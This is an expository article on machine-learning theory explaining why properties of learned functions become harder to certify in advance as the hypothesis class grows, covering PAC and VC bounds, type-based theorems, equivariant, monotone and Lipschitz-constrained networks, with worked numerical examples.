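# Why properties of learned functions are harder to certify in advance as the hypothesis class grows

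## What it means to certify a learned function in advance

A machine-learning system computes a function, such as one that takes a photograph and returns a label, or takes a loan application and returns a decision. The designer chooses a set of candidate functions, called the *hypothesis class*, and a training algorithm searches it for one that fits a collection of examples. People who depend on the result often want proof of how it will behave, ideally before training has picked the function. Such proofs are usually harder to obtain for larger classes. As the class grows, fewer properties hold for every candidate, statistical bounds loosen, the examples leave more of the function's behaviour undetermined, and checking the finished function takes more computation or becomes impossible. These problems have separate causes, though they are easily confused.

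### Training as a search through a fixed set

The way a designer chooses to write hypotheses down determines which rules a program can ever learn. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* illustrates this with a toy program that has to learn on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast) describe a day, which makes 96 possible days. The designer lets the program consider only rules that fix some of the attributes and ignore the rest, such as "sunny sky and strong wind". There are 973 different rules like this, counting the one that rejects every day. "The sky is sunny or cloudy" is not among them, so the program will never return it, however many examples it sees.

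Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out that the choice of hypothesis class comes before the learner sees any data and should therefore rest on prior knowledge of the problem. This order also makes proof in advance possible, because we can reason about the class before training starts, even though we don't yet know which function training will return.

### Properties and certificates

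A *property* is a precise statement about a function's behaviour, such as "the output never falls when this input rises". Much of what people want from a function is hard to state this precisely. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, considers a classifier for photographs of animals. It should presumably recognise a dog as a dog, but anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Robustness and some kinds of fairness are easier to define. A classifier is robust if, for every picture in a given set, the label stays the same under every alteration below a given size. One kind of fairness requires that any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender or ethnicity, get the same decision.

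A *certificate* is a proof that a function has a property, or that it has the property with a stated probability. A good test score is not a certificate, because it covers only the inputs tested.

Bollig's properties all begin with "for every". They are worst-case properties, and a single bad case refutes them. Average properties tolerate bad cases as long as they are rare. The usual one is expected error, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define as the probability that the function h gives the wrong label to a random example (x, y) from the source D that supplies the data:

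L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) random from D.

If D almost never produces some input, the function's behaviour there hardly affects this number.

Two small networks in Bollig's notes make the difference concrete. Both take two numbers, pass them through three hidden units and return one number; only the weights and one constant differ. One network computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The other comes close: it returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). On those three inputs it is a decent maximum. Now take the property "raising an input never lowers the output", which the true maximum has. For positive inputs with x₁ smaller than x₂, multiplying out the weights of the approximate network gives

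output = 0.9972·x₂ − 0.0048·x₁ + 0.07.

Because of the minus sign, raising x₁ from 4 to 8 while holding x₂ at 9 lowers the output from 9.026 to 9.006. A drop that small would barely show in an average error, but it still makes the property false.

### Three claims that go by the name of guarantee

Suppose somebody announces that a learned function is guaranteed to have a property. They may mean any of these:

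- Every function in the class has the property.
- With high probability, the function that training returns has it.
- This finished function has it.

A proof about every function in the class needs no data and no knowledge of the training algorithm. For example, if the class contains only functions whose output never falls when an input rises, the learned function has this property even if training stops too early, the examples are full of errors, or an attacker has tampered with the labels.

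The high-probability claim is about the training procedure and the random draw of the sample. Its standard form is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is PAC learnable if some algorithm, for any ε and δ above zero, returns a function with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when given enough examples. The number of examples needed depends on the class. In the basic version, the class must contain a function that makes no errors. A more general version requires only that the result be nearly as good as the best function in the class. Both versions assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same source D on which the error is measured.

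The guarantee can only hold "probably", because any finite random sample may be unrepresentative. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a learner who tastes papayas on an island where 70% of them are tasty. The learner might taste only bad ones, conclude that every papaya is bad, and be wrong about 70% of the island's papayas. With ten papayas the chance of this is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, and it is not zero for any finite sample. The theorem provides no way to tell whether a particular function came from such a sample. The figure 1 − δ describes the learning procedure over all the samples it might have received, not the particular function it returned.

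A proof about the finished function requires the actual weights. The calculation with the two networks above was this kind of check, although it produced a counterexample instead of a proof. Checking one function doesn't depend on the rest of the class. The exact-maximum network has the property even though the other network, which has the same layout but different weights, does not.

A *certificate in advance* is a proof made before training. The learned function doesn't exist yet, so the proof has to concern the whole class or the training procedure. A *certificate after training* is a proof about the finished function. A proof about the whole class is the strongest of these because it covers any function training could return. If some functions in the class lack the property, no such proof is possible, but training may still return a function that has it, perhaps nearly always. Knowing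 the class alone is then not enough to guarantee that result in advance.

### Why enlarging a class can only remove class-wide guarantees

Let class A lie inside class B. If every function in B has some property, then every function in A has it too, because the members of A are members of B. In symbols, if A ⊆ B, then

{properties that all of B has} ⊆ {properties that all of A has}.

So adding functions to a class never creates a class-wide guarantee, and one added function that breaks the property is enough to destroy it.

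Enlarging a hypothesis class can only remove guarantees, but it need not remove any particular one. Whether a guarantee survives depends on which functions are added, not on size alone. For example, the class of all rising straight lines can be enlarged to all monotone functions on the real numbers, meaning all functions whose output never falls as the input rises. This infinite class includes curves, staircases and functions with infinitely many jumps, yet every member is certified monotone simply by belonging to it. A class with just two functions of a single on/off input, "the output equals the input" and "the output is the opposite of the input", does not guarantee monotonicity, even though it is about as small as a class can be while still leaving something to learn.

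The argument is also limited to comparisons in which one class contains the other, and to claims about every member of a class. Statistical guarantees need separate arguments, and there too the number of functions in a class can be misleading. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that some infinite classes are PAC learnable, and that a combinatorial measure called the VC dimension determines which classes are.

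### An example with four switches

A function with four on/off inputs and one on/off output has 2⁴ = 16 possible input settings. The output for each setting can be on or off, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. Pawelski explains in a dissertation that, in general, n inputs give 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions. For six inputs, that is 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 functions, as calculated in lecture slides from the National University of Singapore.

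The full class includes two smaller ones, the linear threshold functions and the monotone functions. A *linear threshold function* gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and switches the output on if the total reaches a threshold. There are 1,882 of these on four inputs, according to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*. In a *monotone function*, turning an input on never turns the output off, and there are 168 of these on four inputs.

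The monotone class is the only one of the three that guarantees that property. The threshold class doesn't, because weights can be negative. For example, "on exactly when input 1 is off" is a threshold function. OEIS's *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* groups threshold functions that differ only by swapping "on" and "off" for some inputs, and counts 150 groups. Each group contains exactly one monotone function, which results from swapping "on" and "off" for every input with a negative weight. So 150 threshold functions are monotone and 1,732 are not.

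That leaves 18 monotone functions outside the threshold class. One of them is "inputs 1 and 2 are both on, or inputs 3 and 4 are both on". No weights can produce this function. Weights 1 and 2 together would have to reach the threshold, and so would weights 3 and 4, so all four would add up to at least twice the threshold. But weights 1 and 3 together would have to fall short, and so would weights 2 and 4, so all four would add up to less than twice the threshold. Neither class contains the other, so the containment argument does not rank them.

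Suppose the true rule is "on when at least two inputs are on", and the training set gives the correct output for 12 of the 16 settings. In the full class, 65,536 / 2¹² = 16 functions agree with all 12 labels, one for each way of assigning outputs to the other four settings, so the labels rule out nothing on those four. Taking a vote among the 16 functions doesn't help either. *Concept Learning* explains that, for any unseen setting, each function can be paired with another that differs from it only on that setting, so exactly half of them output "on" there.

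How many functions the smaller classes leave open depends on which four settings lack labels. Suppose they are the four with exactly three inputs on. Every pair of inputs is already labeled "on", so a monotone function must output "on" for every triple, and the monotone and threshold classes each have one function left. Now suppose instead that the triples have labels and four of the six pairs do not, namely 1-3, 1-4, 2-3 and 2-4. Monotonicity settles none of these, because no pair contains another, so all 16 ways of labeling them remain. The threshold class leaves nine. Since 1-2 and 3-4 both reach the threshold, the earlier sum shows that 1-3 and 2-4 cannot both fall short, and neither can 1-4 and 2-3.

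| Class | Functions | Every member monotone? | Answers left, triples unlabelled | Answers left, four pairs unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 65,536 | No | 16 | 16 |
| Linear threshold | 1,882 | No | 1 | 9 |
| Monotone | 168 | Yes | 1 | 16 |

In the last column the threshold class, eleven times the size of the monotone one, leaves fewer answers open.

In the column where both small classes leave one answer, that answer is right only if the true rule belongs to the class. Suppose the true rule had been "on when exactly two or all four inputs are on". The 12 labels would be the same, so the monotone class would again force "on" for the four triples, and all four answers would be wrong. The returned function would still be monotone, as certified. A certificate of shape that covers the whole class holds whatever the true rule is, but a claim that the function's unseen answers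 are correct needs a further assumption about the world. *Concept Learning* calls such assumptions the learner's inductive bias, and defines them as whatever one must add to the training data so that the learner's answers follow by deduction.

### Size, expressiveness and succinctness

Calling a hypothesis class "large" can mean any of three things. Its *size* is the number of functions it contains. Its *expressiveness* depends on which functions those are, and its *succinctness* depends on how briefly it can describe a given function.

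The four switches can illustrate succinctness, the least familiar of these. The function that is on when an odd number of inputs are on takes eight lines to write as a list of the cases in which the output is on, with each line naming the state of all four inputs. It takes three operations in a language with an "exclusive or" operation (on when exactly one of two things is on). Both languages can describe all 65,536 functions, so they have the same size and expressiveness and differ only in succinctness. This difference can affect which function training returns, because many learners prefer the simplest function that fits the data and, according to the textbook section *Limitations*, which function is simplest depends on the language used to write functions down.

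The size, expressiveness and succinctness of a hypothesis class each make certification harder in a different way. Size is a statistical problem because the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a bad one fits the sample by luck. A more expressive class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it is also more likely to contain functions that break the property, which weakens proofs about the whole class. It is also more likely to contain functions that fit the same labels but disagree elsewhere, which leaves more answers open on unseen inputs. Succinctness makes the finished function harder to check. A few lines can fix the output on 2¹⁰⁰ settings of a hundred switches, far too many to try one by one, so a proof needs a shortcut that may not exist.

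## Guarantees from the type signature and the architecture

A function's *type signature* specifies the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. On its own, a signature usually proves very little. For example, a byte has 256 possible values, and a function from bytes to bytes may return any of them for each input, so there are 256²⁵⁶ such functions, a number with 617 digits. The signature guarantees that the output is a byte, but any further claim about the output, such as "it is never 255", is false for some of these functions.

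Bollig defines a neural network as a chain of layers, each of which multiplies a list of real numbers by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a fixed *activation function* to the result. *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019) treats the whole architecture as a function with two inputs, the weights and the data. Fixing the weights leaves a function of the data alone, and the hypothesis class is the set of all functions obtained this way. So here too, a certificate given in advance has to hold for all possible weights.

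Some ordinary layers do provide such certificates. Many classifiers end in a *softmax* layer, which turns scores x₁, …, xₙ into outputs

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)).

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its outputs are always positive and sum to one, so they have the form of probabilities. The formula doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, so predictions given a probability of 0.9 may not be correct nine times in ten.

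Leaving a variable out of a function's input can guarantee more. If a function that decides on loans doesn't receive gender or ethnicity, two applicants who differ only in these get the same decision, whatever data the function was trained on. But the guarantee covers only applicants whose other details are identical. A postcode may carry much of the same information, and the function can still use it.

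### Theorems from types

Some type signatures guarantee far more than these. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, shows how to derive a theorem about a *polymorphic* function (one that works for values of every type) from its type alone. The method relies on a result by John Reynolds about the polymorphic lambda calculus, a small programming language.

Wadler's main example is a function r that, for every type X, takes a list of X's and returns a list of X's. The same r has to work on lists of numbers, letters or loan applications. No operation on the items themselves is available for every type, so r can only rearrange, drop or copy them. It follows that changing the items first and applying r afterwards gives the same result as doing these in the opposite order. For any function a,

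r(map a xs) = map a (r(xs)),

where "map a" applies a to each item of the list xs. Let r reverse a list and let a turn a letter into its numeric code. Starting from the letters a, b, c, both orders give 99, 98, 97. Now take the function that removes odd numbers from a list, and let a add one. Removing the odd numbers from 1, 2, 3 and then adding one gives 3, while adding one first gives 2, 4. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a function that removes odd numbers works only on lists of numbers and so has a different signature.

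Wadler derives such equations by reading types as relations. Any relation between the values of two types can be extended to lists and functions. Two lists are related if they have the same length and their items are related pairwise, and two functions are related if they take related inputs to related outputs. Reynolds's theorem is that every function definable in the language is related to itself, whichever relation we start with. If we choose the relation that pairs each x with a(x), then xs is related to map a xs, so r(xs) must be related to r(map a xs), which is the equation above.

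A single test therefore settles how r treats all lists of a given length. If r turns the list 1, 2, 3 into 3, 1, then it turns every three-item list into its third item followed by its first, since any three-item list can be made by applying some function to each item of 1, 2, 3. If we also know that r returns three items whenever it receives three, each output item is a copy of one of the three inputs, which leaves 3³ = 27 possible behaviors on three-item lists. Without the requirement that r work for every item type, there are 16,777,216 raised to the power 16,777,216 functions from three-byte lists to three-byte lists.

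Only one function has the signature "for every type A, from A to A". The theorem for this signature is that any such function f satisfies f(a(y)) = a(f(y)) for every function a and value y. For any value x, let a be the constant function that always returns x. The left side is then f(x) and the right side is x, so f returns its input unchanged. A can be the type of bytes, so of the 256²⁵⁶ functions from bytes to bytes, only the identity is compatible with this signature.

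A more general type signature therefore admits fewer functions and guarantees more about them. The containment argument applies again because every general list function also works on lists of integers, but many functions on lists of integers are not general.

The theorems weaken again when the language gains new operations. If we add an equality test that works on every type, a function can remove adjacent duplicates from any list, and the equation fails for it. For example, if *a* sends both 1 and 2 to 0, then removing duplicates from the list 1, 2 and applying *a* gives 0, 0, but applying *a* first and then removing duplicates gives a single 0. Wadler shows that the theorem then holds only for functions *a* that never send two different values to the same one.

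Unrestricted recursion also weakens the guarantee, because it allows a program that never returns to have the signature "from A to A". Wadler's theorem then holds only for *strict* functions a, meaning those that never return when the computation of their input never finishes. The constant function in the proof above isn't strict, so the proof no longer works.

Neural networks don't get these theorems automatically. Their inputs are real numbers, which they can add, scale and compare, so their signature is as specific as "lists of integers". *Position* (2024), which describes architectures in the language of category theory, argues that designers could specify networks that learn only well-typed functions. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) compiles architectures from type-theoretic specifications. A comparison network with 3.4 times as many parameters as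 a compiled one still got worse on longer words. According to the paper, this happened because attention between segments broke the rule for combining the parts. In most networks with guarantees, the designer takes a more direct approach, picking an equation or inequality and restricting the weights so that it always holds.

### Symmetry through shared weights

A function is *equivariant* to a transformation if transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. Suppose a layer receives one number for each of M objects and returns one number for each. If the objects have no natural order, reordering the inputs should reorder the outputs in the same way and change nothing else.

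An unrestricted layer has M² weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. Reordering can put any object in any other's place. So the weight of an object's own input in its output must be the same for all objects, and the weight of one object's input in another's output must be the same for all pairs. That leaves two free numbers, λ and γ:

outputᵢ = σ(λ·xᵢ + γ·(x₁ + … + x_M)),

where σ is the activation function. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, prove that a standard layer of this kind is equivariant to reordering if and only if its weights have this form. With λ = 2 and γ = 1, and leaving out σ, the inputs 1, 2, 3 give 8, 10, 12. The inputs 3, 1, 2 give 12, 8, 10. For a hundred objects, sharing weights in this way cuts 10,000 of them to two.

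Stacking equivariant layers keeps the property. If g is a reordering and φ₁ and φ₂ are equivariant layers, then

φ₂(φ₁(g·x)) = φ₂(g·φ₁(x)) = g·φ₂(φ₁(x)).

*Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (2017) applies the same argument to other symmetry groups. A network that gives one answer for the whole set can make that answer independent of order (*invariant*) by adding up a representation of each object and processing the total.

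When the true rule has the symmetry, building that symmetry into the network need not prevent it from approximating the rule. According to *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020), invariant networks built from these layers are *universal*, meaning they can approximate any function with the required symmetry. A later result extends this to equivariant networks.

Zaheer and colleagues also trained networks to add up the digits in a set. The training sets had at most ten digits, and the test sets had up to 100 digits as text or 50 as images. Their architecture did much better on the longer sets than recurrent networks, which read the digits in sequence. It guarantees that the order of the digits doesn't affect the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. If a network misreads one image in a hundred, about 40% of sets of 50 images contain at least one misread digit.

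Other symmetries follow the same recipe. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) describes it as solving a set of linear equations. A layer with weight matrix L is equivariant if

L·ρ(g) = ρ′(g)·L for every transformation g,

where ρ(g) is the effect of g on the input and ρ′(g) its effect on the output. Take four sensors at the corners of a square, numbered clockwise, and ask for equivariance to quarter turns. The equations force each row of L to be the previous row shifted by one place:

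output₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃ + d·x₄
output₂ = a·x₂ + b·x₃ + c·x₄ + d·x₁

and so on round the square. The layer has four free weights where an unrestricted one has 16. Equivariance to all 24 reorderings of the corners, which include the quarter turns, would leave two. As with types, asking for more leaves fewer functions.

The shifted rows make this layer a *convolution*, which applies the same pattern of weights at every position. The survey *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a proof by Kondor and Trivedi that layers equivariant to a group of transformations must have convolution structure. It also describes a network by Cohen and colleagues that is equivariant to rotations of a sphere, which they used to classify three-dimensional shapes projected onto a sphere. The guarantee covers only the transformations in the equations, so the four-corner layer is certified for quarter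 turns but not for a ten-degree tilt. It also depends on designers choosing to impose the symmetry, and some have dropped it to improve performance.

### Monotonicity through signs and lattices

A network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and all its activation functions are non-decreasing. Raising an input then never lowers a weighted sum in the first layer, so it never lowers that layer's outputs. Those outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same reasoning applies to each later layer. To keep the weights non-negative during training, *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) trains unrestricted parameters and uses their squares as the weights.

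Forbidding negative weights is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. Bollig's exact-maximum network is monotone, yet three of its weights are −1. The rule therefore excludes some networks that are monotone but whose weights don't make that obvious.

The rule can also exclude too many functions. The common activation function ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that a network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations can only produce convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Such a network can't learn that a benefit rises with the dose and then levels off, although that relationship is monotone.

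Sartor and colleagues recover the lost functions by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, which leaves negative inputs unchanged and sets positive ones to zero. Applying ReLU to αx + 0.5, subtracting 1 and applying the mirror image gives a ramp that rises from −1 to 0 over an interval of length 1/α and is flat on both sides, so it is nearly a step when α is large. They prove that four layers with alternating activations can approximate any monotone function. Using ReLU throughout with weights that are all zero or negative also works, because each layer then reverses the order of its inputs and an even number of reversals restores it.

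*Lattices* are another route, and Sartor and colleagues list deep lattice networks among the early monotone designs. A lattice is a table of output values at the corners of a grid, with interpolation in between. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the table has four entries, θ₀₀, θ₁₀, θ₀₁ and θ₁₁, and the slope in the direction of the first input is

(1 − x₂)·(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂·(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

This slope is a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring corners, so it isn't negative anywhere if neither difference is negative. Two more comparisons cover the second input, so four comparisons certify infinitely many points. But the table doubles with each added input, and a single lattice over 20 inputs has 1,048,576 corners.

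*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a design with several branches, whose output is the smallest of the branch results. Most branches take the largest of several weighted sums with non-negative weights and pass it through a small monotone network. Taking a maximum or a minimum preserves monotonicity, and the minimum also allows functions that aren't convex. The paper proves that the design can approximate every continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on inputs between 0 and 1.

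Monotonicity makes other properties easy to check. Suppose each of 30 inputs can vary between a lower and an upper limit. This box of inputs has over a billion corners, but evaluating a monotone function at two of them bounds its output on the whole box. The function takes its smallest value where all the inputs are at their lower limits and its largest where all are at their upper limits.

Some designers leave the weights unconstrained and add a penalty to the training objective whenever the function falls as an input rises. Such a network can in principle represent anything, but Sartor and colleagues point out that the penalties usually apply only at the training examples. The function may still fall elsewhere, so the penalty can't certify in advance that the network is monotone. Proving it after training can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

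### Lipschitz bounds and certified radii

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A function F is L-Lipschitz if

distance(F(x), F(x′)) ≤ L · distance(x, x′) for all x and x′.

A known L turns a classifier's lead for its chosen label into a guarantee of robustness. Suppose the classifier computes one score per label and picks the highest. At input x the winning score is F_y, the runner-up is F_j, and the *margin* M is the difference between them. Now move the input by a Euclidean distance r, and let u and v be the resulting changes in the two scores. The Lipschitz bound gives

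√(u² + v²) ≤ L·r.

The new margin is M + u − v. Since 2(u² + v²) − (u − v)² = (u + v)², which is never negative,

|u − v| ≤ √2·√(u² + v²) ≤ √2·L·r.

The winner therefore stays ahead of the runner-up as long as √2·L·r is smaller than M. Every other label starts further behind, so the same bound covers it. The label can't change within the *certified radius*

r = M / (√2·L).

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) credits this condition to Tsuzuku and colleagues.

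Suppose the scores are 3.1, 1.7 and 0.4, so that M = 1.4. With L = 1, the certified radius is 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, this allows a change of nearly 0.018 in every number at once, or of nearly 0.99 in a single number. With L = 10, the certified radius for the same scores is only 0.099.

Certifying a larger radius would require more information than L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that for some L-Lipschitz functions, the top score falls by M/2 and the runner-up rises by M/2 at exactly this distance, so the two scores tie.

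A large margin means little if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary image network, a ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz network on the same picture. The ResNet's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

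The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, and designers use this fact to build networks with a known L. A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers, for instance, is 1-Lipschitz. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, and the constant of a linear layer is its *spectral norm*, the most by which its weight matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying the spectral norms of an unconstrained network's layers also gives a valid bound, but it is often too large to be useful. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged. The true constant is therefore 1, but the product of the norms is 4.

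Brau and colleagues sort the methods for constraining a layer into three families. The first adds a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards being *orthogonal*, meaning it preserves all lengths. In practice the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the bound isn't strict. The second lets the training algorithm adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and converts it into one that satisfies the constraint, for example by dividing it by its spectral norm or by taking the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. With two inputs, the exponential is always a rotation, which preserves lengths. The third changes the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

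With the second and third families, the designer knows L before training starts, so the Lipschitz bound is certified in advance. The certified radius at a particular input is known only after training, because it depends on the margin, which the trained weights determine. For example, a network that gives every label the same score is 1-Lipschitz but has a certified radius of zero everywhere. Training therefore has to reward large margins as well as correct answers, and the Lipschitz constraint measurably reduces accuracy.

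In theory, enforcing the constraint through the architecture need not rule out many functions that satisfy it. Brau and colleagues report a proof that 1-Lipschitz *residual* networks, which add each layer's input back to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. It is not known whether this extends to functions with several outputs, such as most classifiers.

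The *attention* layers in the transformers behind today's language models don't fit this approach. They multiply parts of the input by each other, so their sensitivity grows with the input and has no upper limit over all real inputs. Designers have replaced attention with Lipschitz variants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

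A guarantee proved for real numbers can also fail in software. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of test images, although attacks within the certified distance could change the network's answers. A common way of estimating the spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the true value of L is 1.25 and the program uses 1, every radius is 25% too large.

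### Properties that nobody can write down

Equivariance, monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds all compare a function's outputs on two related inputs, so a designer can impose them without knowing the right output for either. This isn't possible for "recognises dogs", the earlier example of a property that nobody can define mathematically.

The properties a designer can write down are necessary for correctness but don't guarantee it. For example, a classifier's label for a dog shouldn't change when the photograph is rotated or a few pixels are changed slightly. A classifier can obey both rules for every picture and still call every dog a cat. Brau and colleagues make the same point about certified radii. If the network is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate proves that it is also wrong about every picture within that radius. Certifying correctness would require access to the true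 answer when the network is in use, and they know of no method that comes close.

A rule can be easy to write down and still be wrong. In many typefaces, a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A digit classifier built to be invariant to half turns provably gives both the same label, so it must misread at least one of them.

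## How statistical guarantees weaken as the class grows

No architecture can guarantee that a network recognises dogs, but testing a function on examples can bound how often it is wrong. Similarly, polling a thousand voters is enough to estimate the views of a whole country. However, training uses the examples to select the function, which weakens the guarantee more when there are more functions to select from.

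### From one function to a whole class

Take a single function h, fixed before anyone collects the data. Its *training error* L_S(h) is the share of the n examples that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far this can be from the expected error L_D(h), the probability of an error on a new example:

P( |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²).

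Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that the two errors differ by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand examples and 95% confidence, this bound is 4.3 percentage points.

We can't apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the function that training returns. The inequality requires the function's outcomes on the n examples to be independent of each other (Sutherland, 2025, *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*), and they aren't, because the learner chose the function by looking at all the examples together.

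Suppose a class contains 1,000 functions whose yes-or-no answers were set by coin tosses, so each is wrong on about half of all inputs. The chance that a given function gets all ten training examples right is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is about 62%. If one does, a learner that minimises training error will return such a function, with zero training error but an expected error of about 50%.

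The usual solution is to bound the gap for every function in the class at once, so that it no longer matters how the learner chose. The *union bound* is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over all |H| functions in the class H gives

P( some h in H has a gap above ε ) ≤ |H|·2·e^(−2nε²).

Again we set the right side equal to δ and solve. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

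√( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The only new term is ln|H|. For a class of a million functions, a thousand examples give a gap of 9.4 points instead of 4.3, and reducing it to 4.3 takes about 4,700 examples. The same bound limits how much worse the learner's function can be than the best function in the class. The learner returns the function with the lowest training error. For both that function and the best one, training error differs from expected error by at most the gap, so the returned function's expected error is at most two gaps higher than the best function's.

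The union bound is pessimistic because it counts overlapping events more than once. For the coin-toss functions, the bound is 98%, but the true probability is 62%. In practice the overlap can be far greater. Sutherland notes that if we change one parameter of a network by 0.00001, the union bound counts the result as a separate function, although the two make nearly the same errors.

### Twenty switches

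Fewer examples are enough if some function in the class makes no errors and training returns a function that fits every example. A function with expected error above ε gets all n examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such bad function survives is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Barik and Dey (2025) set this to at most δ and solve for the number of examples:

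n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Consider functions of 20 on/off inputs, and ask for at most 5% error with 95% confidence. Suppose first that the class contains only *conjunctions*, rules like "input 3 is on and input 8 is off". These are the kind of rule that the program in the water-sport example could learn. Each input has to be on, has to be off, or doesn't matter, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The formula gives

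(21.97 + 3.00) / 0.05 ≈ 500 examples.

So 500 examples are probably enough to eliminate every bad candidate among 3.5 billion, although there are 1,048,576 possible inputs.

If the class contains all functions of the 20 inputs, it has 2^1,048,576 members. The natural logarithm of that number is about 726,817, so the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of possible input combinations.

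A learner that memorises would need fewer examples than the formula gives. If all inputs are equally likely, about 2.4 million random draws cover 90% of them, and guessing on the rest brings the error to about 5%, so the formula's figure is about six times too high here. But if coin tosses set the labels, no method can do much better than memorising, because the label of one input carries no information about any other.

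Doubling the size of a class adds only 14 examples at this error level, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the size. But expressive classes much more than double with each new input. Adding a twenty-first input triples the number of conjunctions, which adds 22 examples. It also squares the number of possible functions, which raises the requirement for the class of all functions from 14.5 million examples to 29 million.

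### Counting labellings instead of functions

The formula gives no bound for an infinite class, such as networks with real-valued weights. Sutherland points out that every class on a real computer is finite, but counting bit patterns still gives only a weak guarantee. For a 100-megabyte network, she calculates that the formula requires 28 billion examples to guarantee a 50% chance of coming within 20 percentage points of the best function.

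The *Week 2 — Lecture Notes* (2026) from Topics in Learning Theory instead count the distinct labellings that a class can produce on finitely many points. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "on when x is at least t", one for every real number t, but they produce only 1,001 of the 2^1000 possible labellings of 1,000 different points. To use this count, the proof compares the training sample of n points with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so the union bound only has to cover the labellings of 2n points.

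A class *shatters* a set of points if its functions produce every possible labelling of the set. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The rules "on when x is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can be on at the left of two points and off at the right. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labellings of n points once n is at least d, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of (en/d)^d grows roughly as d·ln n, so the bound on the gap still shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

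A smaller class can have a higher VC dimension than a larger one. On four switches, the monotone class is much smaller than the linear threshold class, but its VC dimension is 6 and the threshold class's is 5. The monotone class shatters the six settings with exactly two switches on, because monotonicity allows any labeling of them. With 20 switches, the VC dimensions are 184,756 for the monotone class and 21 for the threshold class.

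| Class on 20 on/off inputs | Number of functions | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | about 3.5 billion | 20 |
| Linear threshold | fewer than 2^400 | 21 |
| Monotone | at least 2^184,756 | 184,756 |
| All functions | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

So membership in a class can certify a function's shape even when the statistical guarantee for the class is very weak. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't reliably indicate the strength of that guarantee either. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) cites the class of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

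Bounds based on VC dimension can be very loose. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, gives a sufficient sample size of

(8/ε²)·max{ ln(2/δ), 4d·ln(32d/ε²) }

for coming within ε of the best function in the class, without assuming that any function is perfect. For the conjunctions on 20 inputs, with ε at 5%, this is about 3.2 million examples. Her bound for finite classes gives about 20,000 for the same task. VC dimension is mainly useful where the class is infinite or the count is hopeless.

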